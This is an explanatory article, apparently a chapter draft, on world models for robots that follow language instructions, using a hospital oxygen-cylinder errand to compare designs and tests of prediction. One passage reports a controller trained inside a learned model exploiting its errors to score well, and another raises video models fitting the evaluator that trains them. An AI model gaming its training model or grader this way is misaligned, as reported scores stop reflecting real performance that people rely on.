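# Reliable World Models for Robots That Follow Instructions

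## What the robot has to know and what it is told to do

A robot that follows instructions moves according to a sentence in ordinary language and its sensor readings. To choose a movement well, it also needs to predict what the movement will do. Roboticists call the component that does this a world model, which predicts how the state of the surroundings, or the sensor readings, will change over time, usually given an action. The robot's reliability depends on the language, the prediction, and facts that neither the sentence nor the camera supplies.

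Suppose a nurse tells a hospital robot to "take the oxygen cylinders to ward 4 by the quickest way". The instruction specifies a load, a destination and a preference about the route. It omits nearly all of the physical conditions that determine what an action will do, such as how heavy the cylinders are, how slippery the floor is, who is about to step into the corridor and what a patient on the ward can tolerate.

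The robot first needs to know the cylinder's mass. The gas supplier BOC (2019) lists single full oxygen cylinders from 2.12 kg to 68.6 kg, so the word "cylinder" covers a thirtyfold range. The size letter is a limited guide, because a size D weighs 12.4 kg in that list and 3.9 kg in BOC's *Cylinder instructions*.

The amount of oxygen in a cylinder matters more to the patient than the cylinder's weight. BOC's small CD cylinder weighs 3.5 kg when full. According to its user manual, a full one lasts 30 minutes at 15 litres a minute and a quarter-full one lasts 7. The two look the same unless the gauge faces the camera. The quarter-full one is also only slightly lighter, by less than half a kilogram, because the 460 litres of gas in a full cylinder weigh about 0.6 kg at the density given in BOC's *Compressed medical oxygen* (2014). Mass and contents are both hidden properties, meaning physical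 conditions that an image does not show.

A patient may be breathing from one of the cylinders the robot has been told to collect. Delivering a cylinder to ward 4 also does not mean that a patient there is getting oxygen. NHS England's *Risk of death and severe harm from failure to obtain and continue flow* (2018) explains that staff typically have to remove a cap, turn a valve and set a dial before gas flows. Patient Safety Solutions' *Oxygen Cylinders Back in the News* (2018) adds, from the same NHS findings, that staff seemed to find it hard to estimate how long a cylinder would last, and that small cylinders on high flow were at risk of running out between wards. Jersey Evening Post's *patient safety alert after 120 incidents linked to oxygen cylinder problems* (2023) covered a further year of reports, some of which described cardiac or respiratory arrest. These reports concern hospital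 staff, not robots, but if trained staff make these mistakes, a robot's builder should not assume that whoever gives the instruction has already checked.

### World models and policies

Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, define the "world" as the set of entities relevant to the task, the robot included. For the oxygen errand that means the robot, its trolley, the cylinders, the floor, the people in the corridor and, if the designer remembers, the patient. They write a one-step world model as a probability distribution. For a model that predicts sensor readings it is:

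p(oₜ₊₁ | oₜ, aₜ)

The subscript t counts time steps. The observation oₜ is everything the sensors record at step t, such as camera images, depth readings and the positions of the robot's wheels and joints. The action aₜ is what the robot does at that step, such as sending a command to the wheel motors, and oₜ₊₁ is the observation one step later. The bar means "given". The formula assigns a probability to each possible next observation, given the current observation and action. Some models predict a state instead, such as the positions, speeds or masses of objects.

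A world model on its own moves nothing. The robot also needs a policy, the function that turns observations and an instruction into actions:

p(aₜ | oₜ, l)

Here l is the instruction. It appears only in the second formula because the momentum of a loaded trolley does not depend on what the robot was asked to do. An action-conditioned prediction forecasts what follows from a given action, whether or not the action succeeds. Some models instead make an instruction-conditioned prediction, which takes the instruction in place of the action and forecasts how the scene will look as the robot carries out the instruction. Such a forecast can show the cylinders standing safely in ward 4 without showing whether this particular push would tip them over.

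Neither formula mentions mass. To see where it enters, let m be the mass of a cylinder and split the prediction up by the values m might have:

p(oₜ₊₁ | oₜ, aₜ) = Σₘ p(oₜ₊₁ | oₜ, aₜ, m) · p(m | oₜ)

The last factor is the probability of each mass given what the robot can see. The split assumes that the choice of action carries no extra information about the mass. Suppose a robot knows only that a cylinder is "size D". Holding it up takes about 122 newtons if it weighs 12.4 kg and about 38 if it weighs 3.9 kg. A model that averaged the two would give 80 newtons, which is too little to lift the heavy cylinder and about twice what the light one needs, so the light one would jerk upwards. A sound model keeps both possibilities until there is evidence to distinguish them, and that evidence may come from earlier observations. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018) makes the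 general point that remembering earlier observations improves prediction when sensors show only part of the situation. A robot that has already nudged the trolley, for example, has evidence about its mass that no single image contains.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that maps images and an instruction to robot actions, and it is usually built on a pretrained vision-language model. A world-action model (WAM) is a policy whose choice of action is coupled to a prediction of what the sensors will show next. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang count among WAMs some policies that learn to predict video during training but can drop that part when the robot runs, so a robot using a WAM may not compute any forecast before it moves. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Step Toward World Models*, found that researchers also disagree about whether the term "world model" requires generated video,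 dependence on actions, or prediction in a compressed internal code.

The remaining requirement is grounding, which means tying the instruction's words to the objects, places and motions that would satisfy it. For the oxygen errand, the robot has to work out which cylinders the nurse means, where ward 4 is, and whether "quickest" means the shortest route or the earliest safe arrival.

### Three failures that look alike

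Suppose the trolley tips over at a corner and the cylinders fall on the floor. A bystander would see one event, but it could have at least three causes.

The robot may have misread the instruction, taking "quickest way" as an order to drive at top speed when the nurse meant the short corridor past the lifts. Or it may have understood her but misjudged the physical state, planning the turn for 3.9 kg cylinders when the trolley held 12.4 kg ones. A third possibility is that it had the right goal and the right mass, but its world model wrongly predicted that a tall load would stay upright through a turn at that speed, perhaps because the training data contained no tall loads.

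An engineer can tell a misunderstood instruction, a wrong estimate of the physical state and a faulty world model apart if the robot recorded its goal, its state estimate and its forecast for the action it chose. The nurse can confirm or reject the goal. The engineer can then weigh the load and rerun the forecast with the true mass. If the new forecast shows the trolley falling, the estimate was wrong. If it still shows the trolley upright, the world model was wrong. A robot that cannot weigh its load may need a load sensor, while one that goes to the wrong ward may need more training on language.

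A VLA that outputs only actions leaves no such record. Engineers can still vary one thing at a time by rewording the instruction with the same load or changing the load with the same instruction. This takes many trials and doesn't separate estimation errors from prediction errors well, because a new load changes both what the robot must estimate and what it must predict.

### From Shakey to language models

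Robots had world models long before they had neural networks. Shakey, a wheeled robot that SRI's Artificial Intelligence Center worked on from 1966 to 1972, stored its model as statements in formal logic (Nilsson, 1984, *Shakey the Robot*). The standard entries for each object were type, name, position, room, shape and radius, with no entry for mass. The designers called the list purposely incomplete and meant to extend it when an experiment required. Omitting mass probably did little harm, because Shakey worked among specially made boxes and wedges on a nearly flat floor. The model could also represent uncertainty. It stored error estimates for the robot's own position and could hold a statement such as "box2 is either in room K2 or room K4". Words were grounded by hand, with a NAME entry that linked a person's word, "halldoor", to the door identified in the system as d1.

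Shakey's planner, STRIPS, predicted the effects of an action from a list of statements to delete from its model and a list of statements to add. *STRIPS, a retrospective* states the assumption that an action changes only what its lists mention. So if the robot pushes a trolley, the planner predicts that the trolley will move, but it doesn't predict that a cylinder will roll off on the way unless a programmer anticipated this.

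In the 1980s Rodney Brooks at MIT argued against giving robots a central model of this sort. His robots consulted their sensors continually and built their behaviour out of simple reactions, on the view that the world is its own best model. One of them, Herbert, collected empty drink cans around the laboratory and stored no sensor information for longer than two seconds. The later retrospective *Intelligence without Representation* quotes a passage in which Brooks mentions that critics took him to be rejecting representation altogether. His approach suits part of the hospital errand, since a robot can stop for a person in the corridor using only a distance sensor. But the robot's sensors cannot detect the condition of a patient two floors away, and it has to remember a gauge reading from the gas store for longer than two seconds to use it on ward 4.

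In a third line of work, robots learned the model. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) describes how the winners of a 2004 RoboCup robot football league trained neural networks to predict how steering signals would affect fast four-wheeled robots, then used the networks to plan during play. The same approach produced robots that could use mismatches between predicted and actual motor effects to compensate for faulty motors.

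Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, applied the learned model to raw images. One network compressed each video frame into a short list of numbers. A second network predicted a probability distribution for the next list from the current list, the action and its own memory. A small controller, with 867 parameters in their car-racing task, chose the actions. The two large networks learned from 10,000 runs of random behaviour. The task counted as solved at 900 points. The controller averaged 632 when it received only the compressed frame and 906 when it also received the second network's memory.

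In their other experiment, which bears more directly on trust, they trained a controller entirely inside the learned model to dodge fireballs in a shooting game. The score was the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. A setting called temperature controlled how random the model's predictions were.

| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
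| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random actions | none | 210 ± 108 |

At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the model never fired, so the controller could survive by doing almost anything. It scored almost perfectly in the model but slightly worse than random actions in the game. In other runs, the controller moved in ways that made half-formed fireballs vanish, which cannot happen in the game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that a controller trained this way tends to seek out situations unlike the training data, where the model is wrong. This difference between training and use is called distribution shift. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made the errors harder to exploit, but too much randomness made the task too hard to learn.

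*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the idea to Schmidhuber's 1990 work and considers only the toolkit new. The design is still a standard teaching example, as in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026).

None of these systems could have accepted the nurse's sentence as she spoke it. Language models began to change that in about 2022. SayCan paired a language model with a value function, which estimates how promising an action is from the robot's current state. PaLM-E fed images into a language model, and OpenVLA turned images and words into robot actions. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues think such models capture some of how the world works, but that relying on them alone often limits prediction over long horizons. Researchers have since been combining the two lines of work, and the resulting systems differ a good deal in what an engineer can inspect.

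### What "reliable" has to specify

Reliability is the probability that a robot completes a task without unacceptable harm, over a stated range of conditions and a stated period. This probability can change with the task, the harm considered unacceptable, the conditions, or the period.

How well a controller performs depends on the conditions. The fireball controller trained at temperature 0.10, for example, scores 2086 in one environment and 193 in another. A robot's operating domain is the stated set of conditions in which it is meant to work. For the oxygen errand, the domain would specify the floors, the cylinder sizes, the largest load and how crowded the corridors may be.

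The period matters because small risks add up. If a robot completes 99 per cent of its trips and failures are independent, it has about a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 trips without a failure. That rate may be acceptable for delivering linen, but if the robot delivers oxygen, a patient will probably be left waiting before long.

The harms are the easiest part to leave vague. NHS England's *Use of oxygen cylinders where patients do not have access to medical gas pipeline systems* (2023) sorts the risks of cylinders into patient safety, fire safety and physical safety, and a delivery can be safe in one respect and unsafe in another. Staff must keep valves closed when a cylinder is not in use to reduce the risk of fire, but someone then has to open the valve before the patient can get oxygen. A robot that delivers a quarter-full cylinder on time has navigated successfully, but that cylinder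 gives a patient on high flow seven minutes of oxygen.

Averages can also hide harm. In the table, the controller trained at temperature 1.15 has the best mean score in the actual game, 1092, but one standard deviation below that mean is 536. The controller trained at 1.30 averages only 753, but one standard deviation below its mean is 614. Someone who cares about typical performance would pick the first, but someone for whom a short run means a dead patient might well prefer the second. Further measurement won't settle the choice until they have said which outcomes they cannot accept.

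For example, a hospital could check a claim that the robot can take up to six upright cylinders of known size and contents between the gas store and ward 4 by day, completing at least a stated share of 1,000 trips, with no collision, no fallen cylinder and no interruption to any patient's supply. That result would not cover trips at night or cylinders that nobody had weighed.

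## Choosing how language, prediction and action are connected

Before anyone can test a claim like that, an engineer has to decide how the robot will turn the nurse's sentence into motor commands, and whether it will make predictions in the process. Laboratories have tried five main designs since 2022. To choose among them, the engineer needs to know what each one predicts, where the instruction enters the system, and which physical conditions can affect the output.

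### A language model that picks among skills

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, worked with a kitchen robot that already had a repertoire of short skills, such as "find a sponge" and "go to the table". Their system, SayCan, gives every skill two scores. A language model supplies the probability that the skill's label is a sensible next step for the instruction. A value function supplies the probability that the skill will succeed from the robot's present state. The researchers trained it with a reward of 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one. The robot then performs the skill π with the largest product:

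p(ℓ | i) · p(c | s, ℓ)

Here ℓ is the skill's label, i the instruction, s the current state and c the event that the skill succeeds. Suppose the robot is in an empty corridor when the nurse speaks, and the scores (invented for this example) are as follows.

| Skill | Usefulness for the instruction | Chance of success now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cylinder | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Go to the gas store | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
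| Go to ward 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

Using the language model's scores alone, the robot would try to pick up a cylinder that isn't there. When each score is multiplied by the skill's chance of success, the robot goes to the gas store instead. SayCan then adds the chosen skill's label to the language model's text and scores every skill again, repeating this until "done" scores highest. Once a cylinder is within reach, the chance of picking it up might rise to 0.7, and that skill would then have the highest combined score, 0.42.

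Physical conditions affect the decision only through the chance of success, which the value function computes from the camera image. That number can reflect distance or clutter, but not the difference between a 3.9 kg cylinder and a 12.4 kg one that looks the same. It also leaves out the consequences of failure. A 0.7 chance of lifting a cylinder might mean that the gripper sometimes closes on air, or that the cylinder sometimes lands on someone's foot. Ahn and colleagues derive their rule by assuming that a failed skill makes no progress, so the rule doesn't account for failures that make matters worse.

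The value functions helped SayCan choose skills. Over 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, it chose a correct sequence of skills 84 per cent of the time, against 67 per cent for the language model alone. The gap was widest, at 64 against 18 per cent, on 11 instructions whose correct sequence depended on the current state of the robot and the room. The robot completed 74 per cent of the instructions in the mock kitchen and 60 per cent in a real one.

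SayCan adds a skill's label to the language model's text whether or not the skill worked, so after a failed grasp the text still lists the cylinder as picked up. A follow-up system, Inner Monologue, also adds feedback from success detectors, scene descriptions or people. The same method could presumably add a measurement, such as "the load weighs 12.4 kg", which makes it one of the simplest ways to bring a hidden property into a robot's decisions.

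### Straight from images and words to actions

A VLA doesn't need a list of skills. Its network outputs motor commands, usually in short runs called action chunks, without predicting how the scene will change. In *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control*, Lu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) describe most VLAs as reactive because these models don't represent how alternative actions would change what happens next. They expect problems when an action that looks fine now makes a later step impossible, as when a robot parks its trolley across a door it will need to open.

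A physical condition can influence a VLA if it affected the training demonstrations. If the people who recorded the data lifted large cylinders slowly and small ones quickly, the network may do the same. But an engineer who has weighed the load has nowhere to enter the result, and cannot read from the network what weight its motion is suited to.

The instruction can also stop affecting what the robot does. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that two well-known VLAs, tested on tasks absent from the training data, often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction. The researchers suspect overfitting to picking and placing, which dominates robot data. Their account deserves some caution because they were comparing competing models with their own system. On the oxygen errand, though, the same behavior could lead the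 robot to take a cylinder that a patient is using.

### Frames first, then actions

In a cascaded WAM, a video model first generates frames that show the robot carrying out the instruction. A second network then works out which movements would produce those frames. Roboticists call this second step inverse dynamics, because it runs a world model's prediction backwards. An inverse dynamics model takes two observations and infers an action that could connect them. In the notation of Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?*, the cascade is:

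ôₜ₊₁ = W(oₜ, l)

âₜ = D(oₜ, ôₜ₊₁)

W is the video model, D is the inverse dynamics model, and l is the instruction. Hats mark predicted quantities. The instruction appears only in the first line. If the nurse asks the robot to go gently, the frames have to show gentle motion, because D does not receive the instruction.

The split lets a builder use two kinds of data. The video model can learn from ordinary video, which is plentiful, and the inverse dynamics model can learn from robot recordings that include the actions. The drawback, according to the tutorial by Zhang and colleagues, is that an error in the frames passes straight into the actions.

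A cascade can respond only to physical conditions that are visible in the frames. Zhao and colleagues' inverse dynamics model describes each arm's movement with 12 numbers, which cover where the gripper starts and ends in the image, how its depth changes, how it rotates, and whether it opens or closes, but not force. A frame that shows a size D cylinder ten centimetres off the floor looks the same whether holding it there takes 38 newtons or 122, so a lower-level motor controller has to detect the difference. The 12 numbers also describe only the endpoints of a movement, so they omit any jolt between two frames.

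### Frames and actions together

DreamZero, the system that Ye and colleagues built at NVIDIA, generates video and actions in one network. Its probability splits into the same two factors as the cascade:

p(o′, a | o, l, q) = p(o′ | o, l, q) · p(a | o, o′, q)

Here o′ stands for the coming frames, a for the coming actions, o for the frames so far and q for the positions of the robot's joints. The two designs differ in training, since the cascade's two networks learn separately, while DreamZero's single network learns to produce frames and actions that agree. DreamZero has 14 billion parameters and starts from a video generator already trained on web video. Each forecast covers 1.6 seconds. After the robot has acted, the software replaces the predicted frames with the real ones, which prevents an error in one forecast from feeding the next.

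Ye and colleagues trained it on about 500 hours of varied remote-controlled work in 22 places, including homes, shops and offices. On ten familiar kinds of task, with new objects and surroundings, it made 62.2 per cent average progress, against 27.4 per cent for the best VLA. On ten tasks absent from training, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, the figures were 39.5 and 16.3 per cent. Progress gives credit for part of a task, even when the partial result is useless, such as an oxygen delivery that never reaches the patient. In a separate test on a single-arm robot, 49 per cent progress on unfamiliar tasks corresponded to complete success in only 22.5 per cent of trials.

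DreamZero can represent the same visible conditions as a cascade, as well as any it can infer from recent movement. Its visual memory lasts about 6.6 seconds, which is too short to retain a gauge reading from the gas store until the robot reaches the ward.

Generating video is slow, and some WAMs avoid most of it. One kind stops the video model early and feeds its unfinished internal features to the action network. Zhang and colleagues point out that this leaves the engineer no picture to inspect. Another kind uses video prediction only for training. *World-Language-Action Model for Unified World Modeling, Language Reasoning, and Action Synthesis* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of this kind, WLA-0, which also writes out its next subtask in words. With its image generator switched off, WLA-0 needs about 40 milliseconds per decision. For an engineer, it is then close to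 a VLA, apart from the written subtask, because it outputs no forecast of the scene.

### Searching over actions

In the fifth design, the robot tries out actions inside a world model before making them. The system in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), called V-JEPA 2-AC, does this for a robot arm. It doesn't generate video. An encoder compresses each camera image into a grid of numbers, and a predictor forecasts the next grid from the current one, the arm's position and a proposed movement. Planning then takes these steps:

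1. Encode the current image and an image of the goal.
2. Draw many random sequences of movements.
3. Predict the grid that each sequence would lead to, and add up its absolute differences from the goal grid.
4. Keep the best sequences, centre the next random draw on them, and repeat several times.
5. Make the first movement of the winning sequence, take a new image, and start again.

This method takes no words as input, so something else has to turn the nurse's sentence into a picture, which loses much of its meaning. A photograph of cylinders standing on ward 4 can't show that the nurse wants the quickest way, or whether the cylinders are full. A builder could add a penalty for slow routes to the distance in step 3, but only by hand. To pick up an object and place it elsewhere, V-JEPA 2-AC needed two intermediate goal pictures as well as the final one.

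The predictor learned from under 62 hours of robot video, including failed attempts. These matter because a model can forecast a dropped object only if its training data contained some. The recordings include positions but not forces, so the predictor can learn about weight only from its effect on visible movement. Training minimises the absolute error of a single forecast, so if identical inputs led to two different outcomes in the data, the best the predictor can do is output the more common one or something in between. It can't express that the cylinder is either light or heavy. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) mentions a variant that predicts a probability distribution instead, but its designers have so far verified it only in theory and in toy experiments.

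Compression creates a further risk because a planner cannot use information that the encoder has dropped. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, note that predicting compressed codes does not by itself encourage a model to keep the information that control requires. They added two training goals, recovering the action from successive codes and tying the codes to physical position and motion. Adding the second goal improved planning over the first alone on all four of their benchmark tasks. A builder could also try tying the codes to measured mass, if those measurements are available.

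Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, have since scaled the approach to 8 billion parameters and 6,692 hours of recorded actions from 12 kinds of robot. Their system plans towards a single goal image. They observed that models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after grasping an object, while smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object.

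### Swapping the frames to find the fault

When a cascade fails on an unfamiliar task, either the frames or the inverse dynamics model could be at fault. Zhao and colleagues separated these causes by keeping one inverse dynamics model fixed and changing only the source of the frames. They trained the model, AoE, on 9,637 hours of robot data that excluded the test tasks. They then compared three sources of actions for a simulated robot: a demonstrator's recorded actions, actions AoE recovered from the recorded images of that demonstration, and actions AoE recovered from frames generated by a video model. The video models, Cosmos and WAN2.2, had not trained on the test tasks either.

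LIBERO and RoboTwin are simulated benchmarks, and RoboTwin uses two robot arms. LIBERO-Plus tests models trained on LIBERO under changes such as new lighting, backgrounds and camera positions. The table gives success rates in per cent. VITA is a training method that the researchers added later.

| Source of the robot's movements | LIBERO | RoboTwin, easy | RoboTwin, hard | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
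| Recorded actions | 72.3 | 66.7 | 70.0 | 76.2 |
| Recorded images, then AoE | 57.0 | 65.3 | 60.7 | 47.0 |
| Cosmos frames, then AoE | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| WAN2.2 frames, then AoE | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Cosmos frames with VITA, then AoE | 51.7 | 57.7 | 36.4 | 30.3 |
| WAN2.2 frames with VITA, then AoE | 47.0 | 59.6 | 40.4 | 29.9 |

The abstract describes actions recovered from recorded images as working "almost as well" as replayed ones. That is fair for the easy RoboTwin setting but generous for LIBERO, where success drops by 15.3 percentage points. On LIBERO's long tasks, it falls from 57.8 to 29.2 per cent. With visual noise in the images, it falls from 83.8 per cent to zero. AoE is therefore an imperfect measuring tool, but its weakness can't account for most of the failure. On LIBERO, success is 71.9 points lower with Cosmos frames than with recorded actions, and 56.6 of those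 points are lost only when generated frames replace recorded ones. Allowing 50 attempts instead of one raised Cosmos's success rate to just 5.9 per cent.

Zhao and colleagues looked at the failed videos and found flat-looking grippers, fingers in impossible positions and invented objects, alongside carefully rendered backgrounds. Inspection of that kind is suggestive at best. The better evidence comes from their attempt at a repair. During training, VITA passes each generated frame through AoE and penalises the video model for two discrepancies:

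L = E‖f(oₜ, ô) − f(oₜ, o)‖² + E‖f(oₜ, ô) − v‖²

Here f is AoE's output, ô the generated future frame, o the recorded one, v the target that corresponds to the true action, and E an average over the training data. The first term compares the action implied by the generated frame with the one implied by the recorded frame, and the second compares it with the action the robot actually made. A misplaced finger therefore raises the loss far more than an error in the wallpaper, which barely changes it. This change alone raised Cosmos's score on LIBERO from 0.4 to 51.7 per cent, so the main fault was probably missing detail around the gripper.

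Because AoE is used both to train and to evaluate the video models, they may have learned to produce frames that suit AoE. On LIBERO's object tasks, Cosmos frames with VITA even beat the recorded images, 79.2 to 74.0 per cent, which is a little suspicious. Zhao and colleagues also tried other inverse dynamics models on the finished videos, but the clearest evidence comes from WAMs that choose actions with their own output and don't use AoE when they run. Adding VITA to training raised LingBot-VA's success on LIBERO-Plus from 35.1 to 47.2 per cent, and that of FastWAM, which never generates frames at run time, from 51.5 to 55.9. VITA therefore helps even when AoE isn't used at run time, but these gains are far smaller than the one in the table.

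The method also needs a good teacher. After training on 500 hours of data, AoE recovered working actions in only 1.7 per cent of trials on recorded images of unfamiliar tasks. With AoE as its teacher, LingBot-VA performed worse than it did without VITA until AoE's training data reached somewhere between 3,500 and 5,000 hours. AoE also fails when the gripper stays out of view for long or something blocks the camera, which a trolley stacked with cylinders could easily do.

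DreamZero made some progress on unfamiliar tasks with real robots, so these near-zero scores don't mean that WAMs in general fail at new tasks. DreamZero is a larger system, and it refreshes its forecast with real images every 1.6 seconds, whereas Zhao and colleagues generated their videos from the initial observation.

### Forecasts that show only success

The cascade and DreamZero make instruction-conditioned predictions, while V-JEPA 2-AC makes action-conditioned ones. Some engineers distrust the first kind on the ground that a model asked to show "the robot lifts the cylinder" will show a lifted cylinder, even if this robot could never lift it. The worry is partly right. If the instruction affects the future only through the robot's actions, the two kinds of prediction are related by:

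p(future | o, l) = Σₐ p(future | o, a) · p(a | o, l)

The last factor is the probability that the demonstrators in the training data would respond to instruction l with actions a. An instruction-conditioned forecast therefore depends on both the physics and the habits of the demonstrators, who were usually competent and seldom attempted impossible tasks.

Filtering out failed attempts makes the bias worse. Suppose operators try 100 times to lift a heavy cylinder with a weak gripper and succeed 10 times. If the builder keeps only the 10 successes, an instruction-conditioned model will predict a successful lift every time. An action-conditioned model trained on all 100 attempts could estimate the chance of success at about 10 per cent. This difference comes from the filtering, because an action-conditioned model trained on only the 10 successes would be just as optimistic. So the first question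 for a supplier is whether the training data includes the failures.

The published experiments support part of the argument. In the cross-task study, videos that showed plausible manipulation led to success in about one trial in 200 or fewer on LIBERO, so a convincing picture of the finished task was almost no evidence that the robot could do it. However, a demonstrator had done those tasks, so the study does not test infeasible instructions. By contrast, Ye and colleagues report that most of DreamZero's failures began in the predicted video, and the robot then carried out what the video showed, including poor behaviour. So such forecasts don't always depict success, and they can help people catch a misunderstood instruction. If the video shows the robot reaching for the cylinder beside a patient's bed, someone can stop it before it moves.

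A simple, direct test would be to film the same cylinder twice, once free and once fixed to the floor with hidden bolts, and give a model the same instruction each time. If the images are identical, an instruction-conditioned model and an action-conditioned model must each give the same forecast for both cases, because nothing in the input distinguishes them. This is true however many failures the action-conditioned model learned from. After a first gentle tug, however, the action-conditioned model has an advantage. If its input includes the tug and the cylinder's failure to move, it can forecast that a harder pull will also fail, provided that its training data contained objects that did not move when pulled.

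As a compromise, WLA-0 has a slower mode in which it proposes several action chunks, generates a picture of each outcome, and scores the pictures with a second model trained on successful and failed runs. This should help it reject bad proposals, although the measured gain on LIBERO was small, from 98.6 to 98.9 per cent with six candidates. In Yang and colleagues' equations, the image generator receives the current image and an internal summary but not the proposed actions themselves, so it is unclear how closely each picture depends on the actions it is used to evaluate.

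### Speed, data and the spread of errors

The figures below come from different robots and computers, so only the large gaps mean much.

| Design | Speed | Robot data | How errors spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model picks skills | Scores every skill before each step | Attempts at the skills, labelled success or failure | A failed skill can spoil the ones after it |
| VLA | Up to more than 20 decisions a second | Thousands of hours for the VLAs tested against DreamZero | A wrong action changes the next image, with no forecast to compare it with |
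| Cascaded WAM | Has to generate video before acting | 9,637 hours for AoE, plus video | Faulty frames become faulty actions |
| Joint WAM | About 7 decisions a second for DreamZero | About 500 hours, plus web video | Faulty frames become faulty actions, but real images correct the next forecast |
| Search over actions | About 16 seconds per action for V-JEPA 2-AC | Under 62 hours, plus video for the encoder | The search can favour actions whose outcomes the model gets wrong |

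DreamZero takes 150 milliseconds to make a decision, while V-JEPA 2-AC takes 16 seconds to plan one action. A robot moving at one metre a second would travel 15 centimetres in the first case and 16 metres in the second. V-JEPA 2-AC is still much faster than searching with generated video, which took about 4 minutes per action according to *From Generation to Simulation*. To reach its speed, DreamZero runs on two of NVIDIA's GB200 data-centre processors. The fast version also scored lower on a table-clearing task, with 74 per cent against 83 per cent for a version half as fast, though with 10 trials each that gap could be chance.

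The data column understates how much data the planner can need. Sixty-two hours were enough for V-JEPA 2-AC to bring a gripper within four centimetres of a target in unfamiliar laboratories, but RoboJEPA used about a hundred times as much data. DreamZero's 500 hours of data also had to be varied, because its progress on simple tasks fell from 50 to 33 per cent with the same amount of repetitive data.

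Errors compound over long tasks in every design. When Ahn and colleagues added drawer skills to SayCan, it planned all 21 test instructions correctly but completed only 33 per cent of them. A task of five steps that each succeed 80 per cent of the time would have the same completion rate. The designs differ in how easily an engineer can find the step that failed. SayCan provides a list of named skills with two scores for each, and a cascade provides a video that the engineer can compare with what happened.

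Picking among skills is an old approach, but it suits a hospital that needs a few well-defined jobs done, because staff can test each skill separately and a measured weight or gauge reading can enter as text. A VLA suits fast, varied handling where mistakes do little harm, since it reacts quickly and needs no goal picture. A cascade makes failures easier to diagnose and can use cheap video data, and the case for it is strongest where the gripper stays in view. A joint WAM currently has better evidence for coping with new objects and places, if the hospital can afford the computing and doesn't count partial progress as success. Searching over actions is too slow to steer a trolley down a busy corridor, but it lets an engineer enter a movement that nobody has demonstrated and get a forecast of its outcome. Its best use on the oxygen errand may therefore be to check a few risky moves, such as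 the first lift of an unfamiliar cylinder, while the robot stands still.

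## Checking whether the model's predictions are physically right

A forecast of that first lift is useful only if the real cylinder would behave as predicted. An engineer can test the model with five checks, and a model that passes one can fail the next. The first two test its predictions one step ahead and then over many steps. The next two change the action and then a physical property. The last compares the model's confidence with how often its predictions are correct.

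### One step ahead

The simplest check uses recordings that the model did not train on. The engineer gives the model one moment from a recording and the action the robot took, then compares the model's prediction with the next recorded moment.

A model can have a low prediction error without predicting how objects move. At ten frames a second, most of a corridor looks the same from one frame to the next, so a model that always predicts no change will score well. If a cylinder that fills 2 per cent of the image topples, a model that predicts it will stay standing can still get the other 98 per cent right. A fairer test compares the model with the no-change prediction and measures the error separately on the objects that the robot moves.

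If the model outputs probabilities, the engineer can score it with the penalty −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to what happened. When the cylinder falls, the penalty is 0.69 for a model that gave the fall a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for one that gave it 0.01. The penalty is lower for a model that allows for both possible weights of a "size D" cylinder than for one that uses only the wrong weight.

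### How errors grow over many steps

To look further ahead, the model takes its own forecast as the next input, so its errors accumulate. One way to measure them is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose that from every state, and for every action, the model's distribution for the next step is within e of the true one. After t steps of the same plan, the total variation is at most:

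t · e

While the real trolley and the predicted one are in the same state, their random outcomes can be paired so that the two separate with a probability of at most e at each step. The chance that they have separated by step t is therefore at most t × e. With e = 0.01 and 50 steps, the bound is 0.5. If the model forecasts a 2 per cent chance of a fall, the bound guarantees only that the true chance is no more than 52 per cent.

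This bound is a worst case. Adding the chances counts some separations twice, and correcting for that lowers the bound to about 0.4. Errors can also cancel, and many differences between the forecast and reality don't affect whether a cylinder falls.

Total variation also counts a forecast as completely wrong if it predicts one position with certainty and misses by a millimetre, so engineers often measure distance instead. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by a fixed factor and then adds 1 mm. If the factor is 0.9, as it might be for a trolley braking to a halt, the error after 50 steps is about 1 cm. It is 5 cm if the factor is 1, and about 1.2 metres if the factor is 1.1, as for a cylinder that has begun to tilt.

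The bound fails if e is larger in some state than the engineer thinks. In practice, e is usually an average over recorded drives, and a model with a small average error can still have a large error in a state that no operator drove into.

Replanning from fresh observations helps because each new forecast starts from the real state. If the robot looks again every five steps, the bound for each forecast is 0.05. How often it can look depends on the policy. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, describe action chunks lasting half a second to two seconds, at 10 to 50 targets a second. The policy receives no new observation during a chunk. If the world model predicts one target at a time, a one-second chunk at 50 targets a second is 50 steps, which brings the bound back to 0.5. Fresh observations also can't undo a fall, and some decisions need a long forecast however often the robot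 looks. For example, before the robot enters a narrow corridor, it has to predict whether it can get out at the other end.

### Realistic video and correct physics

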